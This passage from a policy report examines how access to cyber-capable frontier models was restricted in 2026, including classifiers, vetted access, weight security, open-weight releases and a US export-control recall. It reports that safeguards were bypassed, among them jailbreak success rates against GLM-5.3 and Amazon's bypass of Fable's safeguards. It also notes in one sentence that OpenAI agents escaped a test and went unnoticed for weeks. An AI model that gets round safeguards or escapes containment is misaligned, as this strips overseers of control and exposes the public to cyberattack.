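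Hacking ability is much harder to filter out. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* attributes the cyber skills of Mythos Preview to its general ability to understand and modify complex software. If a developer removed every text about security flaws from the training data, the model would still read code well enough to notice them. Removing the code would leave the developer without a programming assistant to sell. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly finds that filtering works better on broad fields of knowledge than on narrow behaviours.

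A law that required only "data filtering" would achieve little, because the term covers very different practices. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes safety filtering that removed pornography and personal data, and leaves harm-specific detection for future models. O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that none of the frontier developers who mentioned filtering had explained precisely what they removed or how they checked the result.

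### Refusals and filters

Most developers rely more on training models to refuse dangerous requests than on removing dangerous knowledge. A model trained this way still has the knowledge but usually doesn't share it. Many developers of hosted models also add classifiers to block dangerous requests and answers.

Users can sometimes get round both, but how often depends heavily on the developer. In September 2026, Anthropic researchers tested GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques defeated the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests, and that the same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and chose the tests, which is reason for some caution about the exact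 gap. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* independently supports the finding that open models have weak safeguards, reporting that safeguards barely hindered AISI's own tests of two other Chinese models.

In cybersecurity, attackers and defenders often ask for the same thing, so a stricter classifier blocks more of both. Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026) that no developer it knew of had safeguards strong and precise enough for a general release of a model like Mythos. By 12 June it had released such a model, Claude Fable 5. Either its engineers made rapid progress or the company became willing to accept more risk or more wrongly blocked requests.

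### Who got Mythos Preview

A developer that can't remove an ability or guard it well enough can instead limit who uses the model. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that only selected defenders would get Mythos Preview, through Project Glasswing. Nolan (2026) reports that the company feared the model would make large AI-driven cyberattacks more likely that year.

The launch partners included Apple, Microsoft, Google, Amazon Web Services, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation and the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. In June it added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries, many of them suppliers to power, water and healthcare systems. Each had to meet Anthropic's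 security requirements. The company estimated that for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

AISI, a government body, had tested the model and counts it among the largest jumps in cyber ability it has ever observed. This is evidence against critics' suspicion that the announcement was a publicity stunt. But companies do benefit from describing their products as too powerful to sell, and *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* compares the announcement with OpenAI's 2019 warning about the dangers of GPT-2, a model far weaker than any sold today.

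### Fable for the public, Mythos for approved users

Since June 2026 Anthropic has sold its strongest model in two forms. The public gets Fable 5, which has cybersecurity safeguards. Baptista and Chen describe Mythos as a version of Fable 5 without those safeguards, open only to vetted organisations. The US government restricted access to both models for a time that June. The split lets Anthropic keep Fable's filters strict, because defenders who need the blocked capabilities can apply for Mythos. But the dangerous version still exists, and the public's safety depends on how well Anthropic vets and monitors the organisations that use it.

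OpenAI gives access to many more people and relies on identity checks. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reports that in April the company planned to expand its Trusted Access for Cyber programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*, individuals prove their identity on a website and businesses apply through an OpenAI representative. Both then get fewer refusals when they do approved work, such as teaching security or looking for flaws responsibly. People who can also show they are professional defenders may apply for GPT-5.4-Cyber, a more permissive model.

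The two companies' access policies have since become more alike. Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that in October Anthropic merged Glasswing with its own verification programme to create three levels of access.

An identity check deters people who want to stay anonymous and gives the police a name if something goes wrong. It can't show what a person intends, and a criminal can steal an approved user's account. Developers therefore also monitor what approved users do, which is how Anthropic found the hacking operations it disclosed in September 2026. Some businesses don't want a supplier to keep records of their work. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a system that looks for misuse automatically without retaining customers' data. This should make monitoring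 acceptable to more customers, but investigators will presumably have less to examine after an attack.

### Flaws found and flaws fixed

By June the Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic also used its models to search important open-source software, and it publishes a running count of the results. On 2 November the count was 37,966 possible vulnerabilities, with 6,009 confirmed valid (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid*, 2026).

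| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that the models reported | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside experts | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Marked as disclosed | 5,087 |
| Marked as fixed | 217 |

Of the models' findings that were reviewed, 94% were real, but there are too few people to check and fix what the models find. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) calculates that Anthropic added almost 12,000 findings between early September and early November but recorded only 15 more fixes.

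The count of 217 was probably too low. VulnCheck, one of the project's sharpest critics, had traced 442 entries in the public catalogue of flaws to Anthropic. At the end of November, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) gave a newer figure of 629 confirmed fixes among the 5,087 flaws, or about 12%. This figure covers only open-source projects, not repairs that companies such as Apple made to their private code. Even so, most of the flaws Anthropic had reported to volunteers and small teams were still open, as far as anyone could confirm.

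Anthropic has started sending some findings directly to software maintainers who sign up for a free scanning service. This removes the wait for a reviewer but gives the maintainers more to check. VulnCheck found that the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had rejected 19 of the 34 published reports from the service and confirmed only 6, all of them minor. Curl is a single, well-inspected project and may not be typical, but the contrast with 94% suggests that the human reviewers were valuable.

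Delay matters more now that other models can find the same flaws. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) says independent rediscovery is becoming more common, so from January 2027 the company will give maintainers 30 days instead of 90 to deal with a serious flaw before it publishes the flaw. A shorter deadline warns users sooner and puts pressure on slow companies. It could also publicise flaws that an unpaid maintainer has had no time to fix, so Anthropic will include a suggested repair with each report where it can, and allow more time for software that is hard to update.

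### Protecting the weights from theft

All these access rules depend on keeping the weights private. A thief who copied them could ignore the vetting, monitoring and classifiers. The copy would also be easy to carry, since a trillion weights at one byte each fit on a one-terabyte portable drive.

A developer can limit how many employees have access to a model's weights, keep the weights on computers that run only approved software, and restrict how fast data can leave the site. At one megabyte per second, a terabyte takes more than 11 days to copy, which gives the security team time to notice. These measures inconvenience the developer's researchers, who need the weights every day.

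Outsiders can't easily judge how well the companies do this. Anthropic announced in November that it had fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. That shows effort, but outsiders can't tell from it whether the remaining issues would let a foreign intelligence service in. A government that relies on trusted access has good reason to demand an inspection, because one theft would undo the arrangement.

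### What still works once the weights are public

Publishing the weights has the same effect on most safeguards as a theft.

| Measure | While the developer keeps the weights | After anyone can download them |
|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | Limits what the model knows | Still slows an attacker, who must find or write the missing text and retrain the model |
| Refusal training | Stops many casual requests | Often easy to train away |
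| Classifiers on requests and answers | Catch many attempts that get past refusals | A user can run the model without them |
| Identity checks | Keep out anonymous users | No effect on downloaded copies |
| Monitoring and bans | Can end an attack in progress | No effect on downloaded copies |
| Staged release | Can be slowed or reversed | Defenders keep the repairs they made earlier, but the head start is over |

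Data filtering is the only safeguard inside the model with good evidence that it survives extensive hostile retraining. But it is better suited to limiting biology capabilities than hacking capabilities, and open models have advanced most visibly in hacking.

Z.ai's release of GLM-5.3 shows how little a temporary restriction can do. The company announced the model in mid-August 2026 and gave selected security partners access first. It promised to strengthen the safeguards and to keep the most sensitive cyber functions for verified users. About two weeks later, it published the weights under a licence that lets almost anyone use and modify them. Z.ai can verify people who use the model on its own website, but not people who run their own copy.

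### The dispute over open weights

AISI warns about open models but also gives a fair account of their benefits. Users can keep their data private, adapt the model to their work, and rely on nobody changing or withdrawing it. Customers who lost hosted access to Fable and Mythos in June 2026 had no such protection. Researchers also need the weights for some kinds of safety work. Open models can cost less to use, too. One long simulated attack cost AISI about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, although the cheapest model also got less far. Lower prices would help a school district that wants to test its own network, but they would also help a criminal.

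Supporters of openness also distrust their opponents' motives. Lawfare cites an Axios source close to the Trump administration who said leading AI companies or their allies lobby for a ban on open-weight models every three to five months. A company that sells access to a closed model gains if nobody can download a free alternative. This interest is a good reason to check the company's claims, but it doesn't make them false.

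The main argument against releasing dangerous models openly is that nobody can undo the release. A developer that wrongly holds a model back can still release it later, losing some months of benefits. When a model's abilities are uncertain and the possible harm is very large, this difference favours waiting.

However, waiting achieves little if someone else publishes an equally capable model. AISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also rated the model's cyber skills as level with those of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February.

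GLM-5.3 then came close to Mythos Preview. *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) reports a comparison in which GLM-5.3 built a working attack in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. In June, Anthropic had predicted that many other companies would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards. One company did so within three months. Defenders had a head start of less than five months between the announcement of Glasswing and the release of the GLM-5.3 weights. On 8 September, Anthropic's public list showed only 202 fixes.

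Tom Uren concludes in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (2026) that the argument over access to Mythos no longer matters. He reads a warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of English-speaking countries, as an admission that governments can't keep abilities like Mythos's from attackers. He is probably right about any particular level of ability, but the restricted models have kept improving too. By Z.ai's own figures, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on a test of building attacks, while Mythos 5 scored 78.0%. Vetted defenders therefore still had the better tool, which helps if they can repair flaws faster than open models catch up.

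Blanco reports that, according to the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, nobody had publicly linked a serious attack to GLM-5.3 by 6 October, more than a month after its release. Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. It is some evidence against the most alarming predictions, but developers can't see what people do with downloaded copies, and break-in investigators usually can't tell which model an attacker used, so such attacks might go unrecognised for a long time. A month is also a short time for a criminal group to build a new tool around a model.

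A country can stop its own companies from publishing weights, but it has much less power over foreign companies. Axios reports that American officials have considered blocking unlicensed access to Chinese models, and letting US companies host them only if they accept liability for any breach. These rules might protect American businesses from a model with hidden faults, but they would do almost nothing to prevent misuse, because a hacker in another country could download the weights without a licence. For the same reason, an American ban on open weights would remove American open models from the market but leave Chinese ones available.

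### Distillation as a way round access limits

A rival that can't get a model's weights may still copy some of its abilities through distillation. The copy lacks the original's classifiers and list of approved users. On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling models on an "industrial scale", according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...* (2026). Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models.

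Keeping Mythos restricted gives some protection against copying, because a rival can't easily collect the answers that only Mythos would give. But Fable is public and shares most of Mythos's abilities, so a rival can still learn a good deal of general programming and reasoning from it. A developer can find and close accounts that send huge numbers of similar requests, but the rival can spread the work over more accounts. Stricter identity checks make that harder but also burden every honest customer.

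People disagree about how much these measures would slow Chinese developers. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (Reuters, 2026) quotes an unnamed American official who says Washington considers distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with the Chinese companies called it one factor among several. Dean Ball, who co-wrote the proposal to regulate large developers by their spending, now works at OpenAI, which would benefit from blaming distillation. Yet Lawfare quotes him as saying that the performance of Moonshot's Kimi K3 can't "be explained away by distillation".

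The way GLM-5.3 was trained supports Ball's argument. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai trained the model specifically to find flaws by having it practise in controlled environments. A company with enough chips can do that without any American model. Stopping distillation would therefore probably lengthen the defenders' head start, but it is uncertain by how much.

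### Who loses when access is selective

Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers will need the most advanced cyber tools. In June, about 200 organisations had access to Mythos Preview, which is about one in a thousand of those who will need such tools if the total is 200,000.

Giving the model to suppliers first is less unfair than it sounds, because it protects many people who never use the model. A small hospital, for example, has no staff to search for flaws, so it benefits more if the company that makes its patient-record software searches for them. But the hospital still has to install the updates, and it may depend on an obscure supplier that Anthropic has never heard of.

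Selective access also affects competition. Amazon, Google and Microsoft were launch partners and sell access to Mythos Preview through their cloud services. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks could improve their products with a model that small rivals could not buy. The partners may well have been the right choice on safety grounds, since so much of the world uses their software, but a private company made that choice and nobody outside it could appeal.

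Without access, independent researchers also can't check whether the model is as dangerous as its developer says or whether its safeguards block useful work. OpenAI's route for individuals helps those who have suitable documents and don't mind giving them to an AI company. It helps less when a researcher is hiding their identity from a repressive government. That researcher's requests may also look much like those of the attackers the check is meant to stop.

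## What happened when the United States put two AI models under export control?

Until June 2026, Anthropic decided who could use its strongest models. On 12 June, the US government used export controls, the rules on what companies may send abroad, to require a licence before any foreign national could use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. It had never before used such controls to pull a commercial AI product off the market. The government lifted the controls after 18 days, leaving unclear whether it had the legal power to impose them.

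### From release to recall

Anthropic released both models, the public Fable and the less restricted Mythos, on 9 June. A person close to the company said the government had helped test Fable and approved its release, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way round some of Fable's safeguards. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, reports that officials heard about this through Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy. Officials tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release.

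At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. It required the company to have a licence to export or transfer the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). This included foreign employees at Anthropic's offices in the United States. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for disobedience, and the company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026).

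The order allowed Americans to keep using the models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. The UK's AI Security Institute lost access while it was still evaluating them. Reddie says the total shutdown may also have served a political purpose, and it presumably put more pressure on the government than a partial one would have.

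On 26 June Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but only for a list of approved organisations and for foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the department had assessed the risk of diversion and found the safeguards appropriate. Mythos came back before Fable, even though its safeguards were weaker. This makes sense if officials cared mainly about who was using the model, because Mythos went to known organisations and Fable to the public.

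Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. According to Spencer Fane, Anthropic committed to detect and address security risks, work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to bring back the licence requirement "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". He gave no criteria for that decision and no right to a hearing or an appeal.

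### Two accounts of the danger

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises the government's side, as David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, gave it in public. Sacks said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had shown that someone could bypass Fable's safeguards, and that the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model. He said that Anthropic refused, putting a consumer product ahead of safety, and that the bypass made a "cyber weapon" usable.

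In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued the same evening, Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, which had revealed a few minor flaws that were already known. It warned that applying the same standard to every developer would stop almost all new releases.

After a two-week joint review with officials and Amazon, Anthropic acknowledged in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that in one case the model had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. The company had not mentioned this on 12 June. But every model Anthropic tested could write the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smallest.

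Anthropic ran those tests itself, but it had some outside support. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, some from Nvidia and Adobe, signed a letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. The Commerce Department had treated the safeguards as an emergency, but Anthropic reports that the department's own AI testing centre, CAISI, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong.

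Still, these tests show only that the flaws in Amazon's report were unremarkable. Fable has the abilities of Mythos behind its safeguards, so officials could reasonably worry that a small gap was an early sign of a larger one. Anthropic expected that someone would eventually find a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. That risk is a good reason to demand a quick repair, but a weaker reason for an immediate recall, because it applies to any strong model that depends on safeguards.

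The dispute ended with Anthropic training a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also blocks harmless programming requests from ordinary users more often.

The government may have had other motives. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put the company on a national security blacklist. Rozenshtein notes that officials reportedly had no plans to control other models with similar hacking abilities. That looks like retaliation, but officials may also have focused on Anthropic because Amazon's report had drawn their attention to it. Even the Center for American Progress, a think tank that strongly criticises the administration, accepts that another president might have done the same.

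There were also reports that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, points out that this account had a single source and that Anthropic says officials never raised the matter. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* cites an official who gave Axios a different explanation. The official wanted the model locked down until the government had strengthened its own security, which might take a few weeks. This explanation fits a general recall better than an export limit, because an American criminal could exploit weak government systems as easily as a foreign spy could.

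### The legal steps

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department restrict exports of civilian technology that also has military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) usually does this by publishing a rule or adding an item to a public list, but it can act much faster by privately notifying one company, in an "is informed" letter, that it now needs a licence for certain transactions.

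BIS has sent such letters fairly regularly to American firms that sell chips or chipmaking equipment to China. They normally concern particular customers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). The letter to Anthropic was unprecedented in its breadth because it covered every foreign national in the world.

Lutnick cited two legal provisions. One, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), is in the 2018 act's section on emerging and foundational technologies that are essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before. The text on govinfo allows "interim controls", including a letter to one company, on technology that the government has identified under an earlier subsection, which requires public notice and comment.

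On 18 June, four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether the department had followed the notice process before treating the models as an emerging technology and, if not, what allowed it to skip that step (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). The objection is serious because the government's power to impose interim controls may not have applied if it had not properly identified the technology first.

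Lutnick also cited section 744.22 of the regulations, BIS's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*. It forbids a company to export a controlled item without a licence if the company knows it is intended for military intelligence in certain countries, including China, Russia, Belarus and Venezuela. It also lets BIS require a licence when it sees an unacceptable risk that an item will go to military intelligence in those countries.

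In *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the law firm Mayer Brown finds some factual basis for that fear in the models' reported hacking abilities. But the firm knows of no precedent for using this rule to require a licence for every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose. The department could answer that a Russian agency might get access through a front company in Norway. But the agency could also use a front company in Delaware, which would not count as foreign because the definition depends on where a company is incorporated.

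The order could apply to people inside the United States because of the "deemed export" rule. Under this rule, if a company releases controlled technology to a foreign person in the United States, the release counts as an export to that person's country. For example, if a company gives the plans for a controlled machine to an Indian engineer who is in San Francisco on a temporary visa, that counts as exporting the plans to India. Lawful permanent residents do not count as foreign.

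### Does answering a prompt export anything?

The order was lawful only if Anthropic was exporting something. There are three candidates, and they affect different people.

| Possible export | Does an ordinary foreign user receive it? | Main difficulty for the government |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | No, they stay on servers the company controls | A control would reach foreign employees but not customers |
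| Particular answers | Yes | The letter did not say which answers were dangerous |
| Access to the running model | Yes | BIS had long treated remote access as outside export control |

Rozenshtein considers model weights the clearest case because they are the technology itself. Controlling them could still backfire by excluding some foreign researchers who might be needed to repair the safeguards.

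The Biden administration had put some model weights on the control list in January 2025 through its AI Diffusion Rule. The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025, according to the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. Mayer Brown describes the rule as unenforced, which would mean it is still formally in place. Lutnick did not rely on it in either case, and it did not address people who only send prompts to a model.

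A person who uses Fable over the internet sends text and gets text back, without seeing the weights or the source code. BIS has published three advisory opinions on software used over the internet, from 2009, 2011 and 2014. According to Mayer Brown, they hold that remote access is not an export if the provider does not transfer the technology or source code. The opinions were still on the bureau's website in June 2026, and cloud companies have relied on them for years.

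The Harvard Law Review essay also cites a 2016 rule in which BIS explained that having potential access to a technology does not amount to receiving it. The essay concludes that it would be "a considerable stretch" to say that an answer from Fable releases the technology behind it.

In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate remote access to controlled technology. Critics of the order take this as a sign that BIS did not already have this power. The vote is some evidence for their view, but legislators sometimes pass a bill to confirm a power that an agency arguably has.

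The government's best reply is probably that foreign laboratories can distil a model through ordinary access, by training their own models on its answers. If enough answers can reproduce much of a model's ability, access may give a rival something close to the technology itself. Anthropic has often complained that Chinese companies distil its models, which makes it harder for the company to call access harmless.

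The Harvard Law Review essay responds by comparing a model's answers to object code. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and convert it into object code, which computers run. A skilled person can work backwards from object code to source code, though it is slow and difficult, but the deemed-export rule excludes object code. The essay argues that if the possibility of laborious copying does not make sharing object code a controlled release, it should not make sharing a model's answers one either.

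The analogy is helpful but inexact, because distillation may be much cheaper than reverse engineering a large program. A more basic problem is that distillation takes huge numbers of answers, so the risk of distillation could justify limits on suspicious accounts but hardly explains why one person asking one question should need an export licence.

Rozenshtein suggests that a model's answer might itself be "technology" if it contains certain information, which would avoid the argument about release because the user plainly receives the answer. The regulations define "technology" to include information that someone needs to develop or use a controlled item, such as software for cyberattacks. But Lutnick's letter named two models and did not identify any controlled item that their answers would help to make. A control on dangerous answers would also not cover most of what Fable does, unless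 the government could show that Anthropic's filters did not work.

The Treasury has gone further under a different law, and its sanctions on Russia already restrict certain cloud services. However, that law protects "informational materials" from control, and Congress gave the Treasury and Commerce different powers. The government's case was therefore probably strongest for foreign employees who handled the weights and weakest for the millions of ordinary users.

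### The Legion lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued the government in Washington on 23 June, before Anthropic itself had gone to court. The San Jose company makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers. Its software team includes Canadians who work from Canada, so it would have been affected even if Anthropic had managed to keep the models running for Americans.

The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential" and asked the judge to cancel the order. Legion also planned to ask for a temporary block on enforcement. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Legion argued that it had a contractual right to use Fable and that the order exceeded the Export Control Reform Act.

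The government lifted the controls a week later, and there appears to be no reported ruling on whether they were lawful. American courts generally do not decide disputes that have ended. They sometimes make an exception if the government could easily repeat what it did, and Legion could argue that this applies because Lutnick expressly kept the right to reimpose the controls. Without a ruling, other developers can't know whether they could successfully challenge a similar letter.

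### GPT-5.6 and the voluntary arrangements

OpenAI is not publicly known to have received such a letter, but it still changed its launch plans. On 26 June, the day the government partly restored Mythos 5, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 for a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. The company said it did this at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had planned an open launch and called the change "bad news". Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, quotes him as saying the process was not quite "optimal".

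On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch. The delay lasted only 12 days, but the timing of the public launch appears to have depended on a government decision.

Executive Order 14409, signed ten days before the letter to Anthropic, had already set up voluntary reviews of up to 30 days. The framework for these reviews was still secret in mid-October, and Conner notes that it was unclear whether it allowed developers to share their models with foreign governments. That matters to the UK's AI Security Institute, which needs early access to do its own tests.

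The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September, added another set of voluntary commitments. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains that the administration now uses "Super Intelligence" for all AI, not only for systems far beyond human ability. On 3 December, the White House announced that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start work before they know what standards to apply.

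These commitments concern how a company is run, while the June letters and the GPT-5.6 preview concerned who could use a particular model. An auditor may find that a company ignores its own safety rules, but hiring an auditor does not give the government a say in the company's next release.

### Is this a licensing system?

The Center for American Progress calls these arrangements "de facto licensing" and says they are voluntary "in name only". Transformer made a similar criticism the day after the recall, though it thinks some government oversight of dangerous models is probably necessary. The administration says developers take part by choice. Executive Order 14409 states that nothing in the relevant section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

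The letter to Anthropic did not strictly contradict that sentence, because Lutnick relied on export law, not the executive order. But between 12 and 30 June Anthropic was under a licence requirement in the ordinary sense, because it needed the government's permission to let any foreign national use Fable. Compliance was mandatory, with criminal penalties for violations.

OpenAI's case is less clear. The government made a request, and OpenAI would have faced no penalty under any known rule for refusing. However, a competitor had just declined a similar request, and OpenAI could reasonably expect the same consequences if it did too. A company has little freedom to refuse a request from a government that can ban its product, even if nobody mentions a ban.

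The charge that the government was licensing AI models is therefore largely right about the pressure on leading developers but wrong about the form, because developers faced some of the burdens of licensing without its protection. In a proper licensing system, a company knows what it must prove, and approval gives it some protection. Fable had reportedly passed a government review before its release, but the government recalled it three days later.

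The pressure appears to have eased. In an interview on 2 September, reported in Axios' *Lutnick* (2026), Lutnick was asked whether he trusted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He replied, "We trust Anthropic," and added that the company had "done what we asked". His answer suggests that a company's standing depended partly on its willingness to cooperate, which has little to do with how dangerous its models are.

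An administration could also use the same discretion to favour its friends. The Center for American Progress imagines one that approves one political party, but not the other, as a trusted partner before an election. Nobody has shown that anything like this has happened, but outsiders would struggle to find out if the criteria and the list of partners are secret.

### Defining the category by name

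The June letter defined its category simply, by naming two products. Anthropic knew at once which models it had to control, and officials did not have to count computing operations or agree on a test score. This is an advantage in an emergency, when there may be no time to write a general definition.

The American list of explosives also consists of names, but it is based on a public definition, so a manufacturer can work out why a substance is listed and whether a new one might be added. Lutnick published no such definition for AI models. Other developers had to guess why he had chosen these two, and each plausible reason implies a different category of models.

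| Possible reason for choosing Fable | Other models the same reason would cover |
|---|---|
| It could produce the results in Amazon's report | Every model Anthropic tested, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 |
| Someone had found a way round its safeguards | Probably every model with safeguards, since none are perfect |
| The model behind the safeguards was better at hacking than any other | In June 2026, perhaps only Mythos 5 |
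| Foreign military intelligence could use it | Almost any capable model |

Hoefer sees a choice between two theories of control. Under the "incremental-risk" theory, the government restricts a model only if the model gives an adversary something it can't get elsewhere. Anthropic's defence relied on this theory. Under the "capability-based" theory, a dangerous ability is enough reason to restrict a model, even if many other models have the same ability.

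The incremental theory is closer to the idea of uplift, and it avoids burdening American companies when a restriction would achieve nothing. But it requires officials to know what every other model can do, including foreign ones. The capability theory is easier to apply, and it lets officials act before they are sure an ability is new. Hoefer considers this a strong advantage because nobody can take back an ability that has spread. The theory's weakness is that nearly every frontier model has some ability an official could call sensitive. Naming a model lets the government avoid choosing between the two theories, and developers can't predict what the government will do next.

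Model names also go out of date. By November, Anthropic had released Mythos 5.2, and a letter that covers "Mythos 5" might not cover a later version. BIS could send another letter each time, but each small change to a model would leave some doubt about whether the old letter still applied. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could instead publish technical criteria in its temporary category for newly controlled items. All developers could then check their models against the same standard. Hoefer would similarly like a published rule linking specific CAISI test results to specific restrictions.

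Even a well-written export rule would be hard to apply to open-weight models. The regulations exempt software that is already widely available, and Reddie observes that open-weight models have so far not been subject to licensing. If Anthropic had published Fable's weights on 9 June, no one could have recalled the copies downloaded before the letter of 12 June.

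## What powers to approve, stop or withdraw a model are proposed?

The recall of June 2026 relied on an export law that Congress had not written with AI models in mind. Other American laws and proposals create powers specifically for AI. The weakest, which were the only ones that had become law by December 2026, require developers to publish a safety plan. The strongest would bar developers from releasing a model until a regulator approves it.

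| Power | Who decides | Required finding | How fast | Appeal | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety plans and incident reports (SB 53, RAISE Act) | The developer | None | Reports due in 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York | Not applicable | SB 53 in force, RAISE Act from 1 January 2027 |
| Annual audits (SB 315) | An outside auditor | None | Once a year | Not applicable | Enacted, audits from 2028 |
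| Court order (Anthropic's draft) | A court | Imminent catastrophic risk | Once the government has proved its case | Presumably a higher court | Leaked draft, under revision |
| Emergency suspension (FRONTIER Act) | Secretary of Commerce | Imminent catastrophic risk | At once | Hearing in the department, then a court | Bill |
| Shutdown order (AI Kill Switch Act) | Secretary of Homeland Security | Loss of control | Not reported | Not reported | Bill |
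| Blocked release (Senate draft) | Unsettled | The model is unsafe | Before release | Federal court | No published text |
| Approval | A regulator | The developer has shown the model is safe | Before training or release | Depends on the statute | Proposals |

### Safety plans and incident reports

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that SB 53 also protects whistleblowers and gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident. New York will allow only 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. None of these rules lets an official hold back a model, so a developer can publish an alarming test result and release the model the same day if its own framework allows it.

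The FRONTIER Act would create similar duties nationally. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026 with five cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Under the text published by the U.S. House of Representatives, a developer would have 72 hours to report an incident to the Commerce Department, and 24 hours to tell the police if someone might soon die or suffer serious injury. The 72 hours would start when the developer has good reason to believe an incident has happened. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice that its agents had escaped a test in the summer of 2026, so even a report made on time could have arrived more than two weeks after the escape.

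The bill would also require large developers to report to the department about every three months, summarizing the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. Most release-based rules don't cover these risks.

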